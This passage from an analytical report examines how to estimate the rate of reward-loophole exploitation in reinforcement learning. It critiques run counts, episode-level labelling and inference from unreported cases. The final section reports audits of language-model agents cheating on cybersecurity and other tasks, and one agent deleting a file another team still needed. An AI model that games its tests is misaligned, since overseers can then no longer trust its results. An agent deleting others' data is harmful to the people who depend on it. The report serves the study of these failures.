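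People may also leave a known loophole in place so that new scores can be compared with old ones. Krakovna and colleagues note that when researchers use Atari games to compare algorithms, it does not matter whether an agent solves the task by exploiting a loophole. From that point of view, the exploit is even a good sign. A benchmark can also be standard without being well tested, as HumanoidBench showed.

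Exploit rates will therefore tend to be lower on established benchmarks such as Hopper than in first drafts of a reward function for a new task, so a rate from one group will be a poor estimate for the other.

### How one experiment can swamp the count

Thomas and colleagues mention that Andrychowicz and colleagues trained around 250,000 agents in 2020 to study the effects of more than 50 design choices. Agarwal's team trained 13,000 agents, an unusually large number, to measure the reliability of Atari scores. The 2020 experiment used about 19 times as many agents but only a few standard tasks.

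In the invented field described earlier, 2,000 of the 100,000 runs (2%) end in an exploit. If another team adds 250,000 runs on well-tested tasks and none of them ends in an exploit, the rate falls to 0.6%. If the added tasks instead contain a loophole that one agent in ten exploits, the rate rises to 7.7%. The rate changes in both cases even though the other researchers write rewards as well as before.

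Counting runs also makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose 250,000 agents trained on five tasks without a single exploit. Those runs tested only five reward functions, so up to 45% of comparable tasks could still have a loophole. At that rate, the chance of seeing none in five tasks would be 0.55⁵, or about 5%. Treating every run as an independent test would instead put the 95% upper limit on the exploit rate at about 0.001%.

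Many runs in such an experiment also fail by design, because it is meant to find which settings work badly. A run-level rate counts them as attempts to learn the task, although nobody would use those settings in a real project. Counting each reward function once keeps a team's computing budget from determining the answer.

### What can one infer from silence?

Fifty-three of the 57 Atari games have no exploit in the table. This may be because agents generally played them as intended, an explanation that has some support. Researchers trained agents on these games for years, and a score of nearly a million in Q*bert is hard to overlook. People also had some reason to report exploits, because a good one makes an entertaining story and Krakovna's spreadsheet credits those who point out examples.

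The size of some experiments partly supports this view. Agarwal's team trained 500 agents on each of 26 games. If each run on a game had just a 1% chance of ending in an exploit, the chance of at least one exploit in 500 runs would be over 99%. But the team was studying scores, and would have had to watch the agents to recognise an exploit that scored within the normal range. The agents also had only two to three hours of play, so they may have been too weak to find difficult loopholes.

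Some of the runs that curated lists leave out failed to learn. Around 30% of runs failed this way in the small collection of seed experiments, and the share could be much higher for a new task with a sparse reward. These failed runs provide little evidence about whether the reward has a loophole.

Curated lists also miss exploits that designers fixed but didn't report, since most had no reason to tell anyone. In the survey of 24 practitioners, 29% had changed their latest reward after the agent exploited a loophole. At that rate, 1,000 projects would produce about 290 repaired exploits, nearly five times the number of entries on the list.

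Finally, agents may have exploited their rewards without anyone noticing. This is most likely where people looked only at returns, because an exploit can produce returns as high as good play does.

How much silence should reassure us depends on the chance that somebody would have reported an exploit if there had been one. Let p be the initial probability that a task has been exploited, and r the chance that such an exploit would reach the list. If the list contains nothing, the probability becomes

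p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + 1 − p].

Suppose the prior probability of a reward bug, p, is 20%. If the chance that a bug would be reported, r, is 90%, as it might be for a spectacular exploit in a popular game, the lack of a report lowers the probability to 2%. If r is 10%, as it might be for a subtle flaw in a company's private simulator, the probability falls only to 18%. The lack of reports about Breakout is therefore mildly reassuring, but it would be almost no evidence about a warehouse robot that nobody outside the company has seen.

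### A study that counted episodes

Measuring the rate properly requires inspecting a defined set of runs, including those that trained as intended. Shihab and colleagues attempted something similar in 2025, using episodes instead of runs. How they labelled the episodes gives further reasons to doubt their 21.3% hacking rate.

Three researchers and two industry practitioners proposed a true objective for every environment and revised their proposals over three rounds until they agreed. The objectives included completing the game for Atari games and using energy efficiently for MuJoCo robots. Three experts then labelled 2,156 episodes. Their agreement was high, at 0.847 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

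Agreement between experts doesn't make the definition a good one. A robot that wastes energy when the task rewards it mainly for running fast has fallen short of a goal that the panel chose later, but most people would not call this an exploit. Shihab's team put only 39.8% of the hacking they found, or about 8.5% of the labelled episodes, under "specification gaming". That category is the closest to a reward exploit as this report uses the term. The team also rated 82% of the cases as low or medium in severity.

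For the other 13,091 episodes, they used six automatic detectors and counted an episode as hacking if at least three flagged it, which gave an overall rate of 23.7%. They acknowledge that this is circular, since the detectors both find hacking and define it. The similarity between 21.3% and 23.7% therefore only weakly supports either figure, especially because the team had tuned the detectors on the expert labels.

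The results are also strange. The team built three environments to provoke reward hacking, and these should have had higher rates than ordinary Atari games, yet the team reported its highest rate (28.7%) for Atari. Perhaps the three environments were bad at provoking reward hacking, or perhaps the labels captured something other than exploits.

Other details are hard to reconcile. The paper gives a 21.3% hacking rate for the 2,156 expert-labelled episodes, but elsewhere describes training a comparison method on the same number of "non-hacking" episodes. The discussion states that hacking was 31.2% higher in tasks with a fixed set of actions than in robot control, but 31.2% is the detectors' rate for Atari itself. The paper also combines all 15 environments with five algorithms. Two of these, DQN and Rainbow, normally choose from a fixed set of actions, and the paper does not explain how they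 controlled robots whose joints take continuous commands.

Even without these problems, a rate per episode would not measure how many runs involved hacking. If an agent trains for 1,000 episodes and discovers an exploit at episode 600, it may hack in 40% of its episodes, but counted by run, the rate is 100%. The study is useful as an example of what researchers would need to record, but its design doesn't support 21.3% as an estimate for ordinary reinforcement learning.

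### Counts from language-model agents

Since then, the most careful counts have come from tests of language models that act as agents. Unlike the other agents in this section, these models were first trained on large amounts of text. The tests measure how finished models behave on set tasks, not how training runs turn out. "Cheating" in these tests often includes breaking an explicit rule, which an agent trained from scratch on Q*bert could not have understood.

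Collections that don't count total runs have also grown much larger for these systems. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 unverified reports of AI agents misbehaving. A language model sorted them into categories and labelled 217 (6%) as reward hacking. The 6% is a share of complaints, and nobody knows how many times people used the agents without complaining.

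Britain's AI Security Institute recorded the total number of runs when it tested five models on cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports attempted cheating in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, depending on the model. The highest rate is 67 of 475 runs, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 17%. Krakovna's list doesn't include the total number of runs, so no such interval can be calculated for it.

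Closer inspection can greatly change how much cheating is found. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 records of 22 models attempting 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of attempts were passes without cheating. Cheating accounted for 37.1% of passes, or about 15% of all attempts. An earlier audit by the American standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of logs from a similar set of tasks, and another study had found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. The models and units differ, so the audits don't measure how much the earlier reviewers missed, but they make a lack of reported cheating weaker evidence that there was none.

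The rate also depends heavily on the system. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on the same scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The individual figures are uncertain, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, and the definition of cheating is broad. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. These percentages cannot substitute for the missing rate among agents trained from scratch before 2022.
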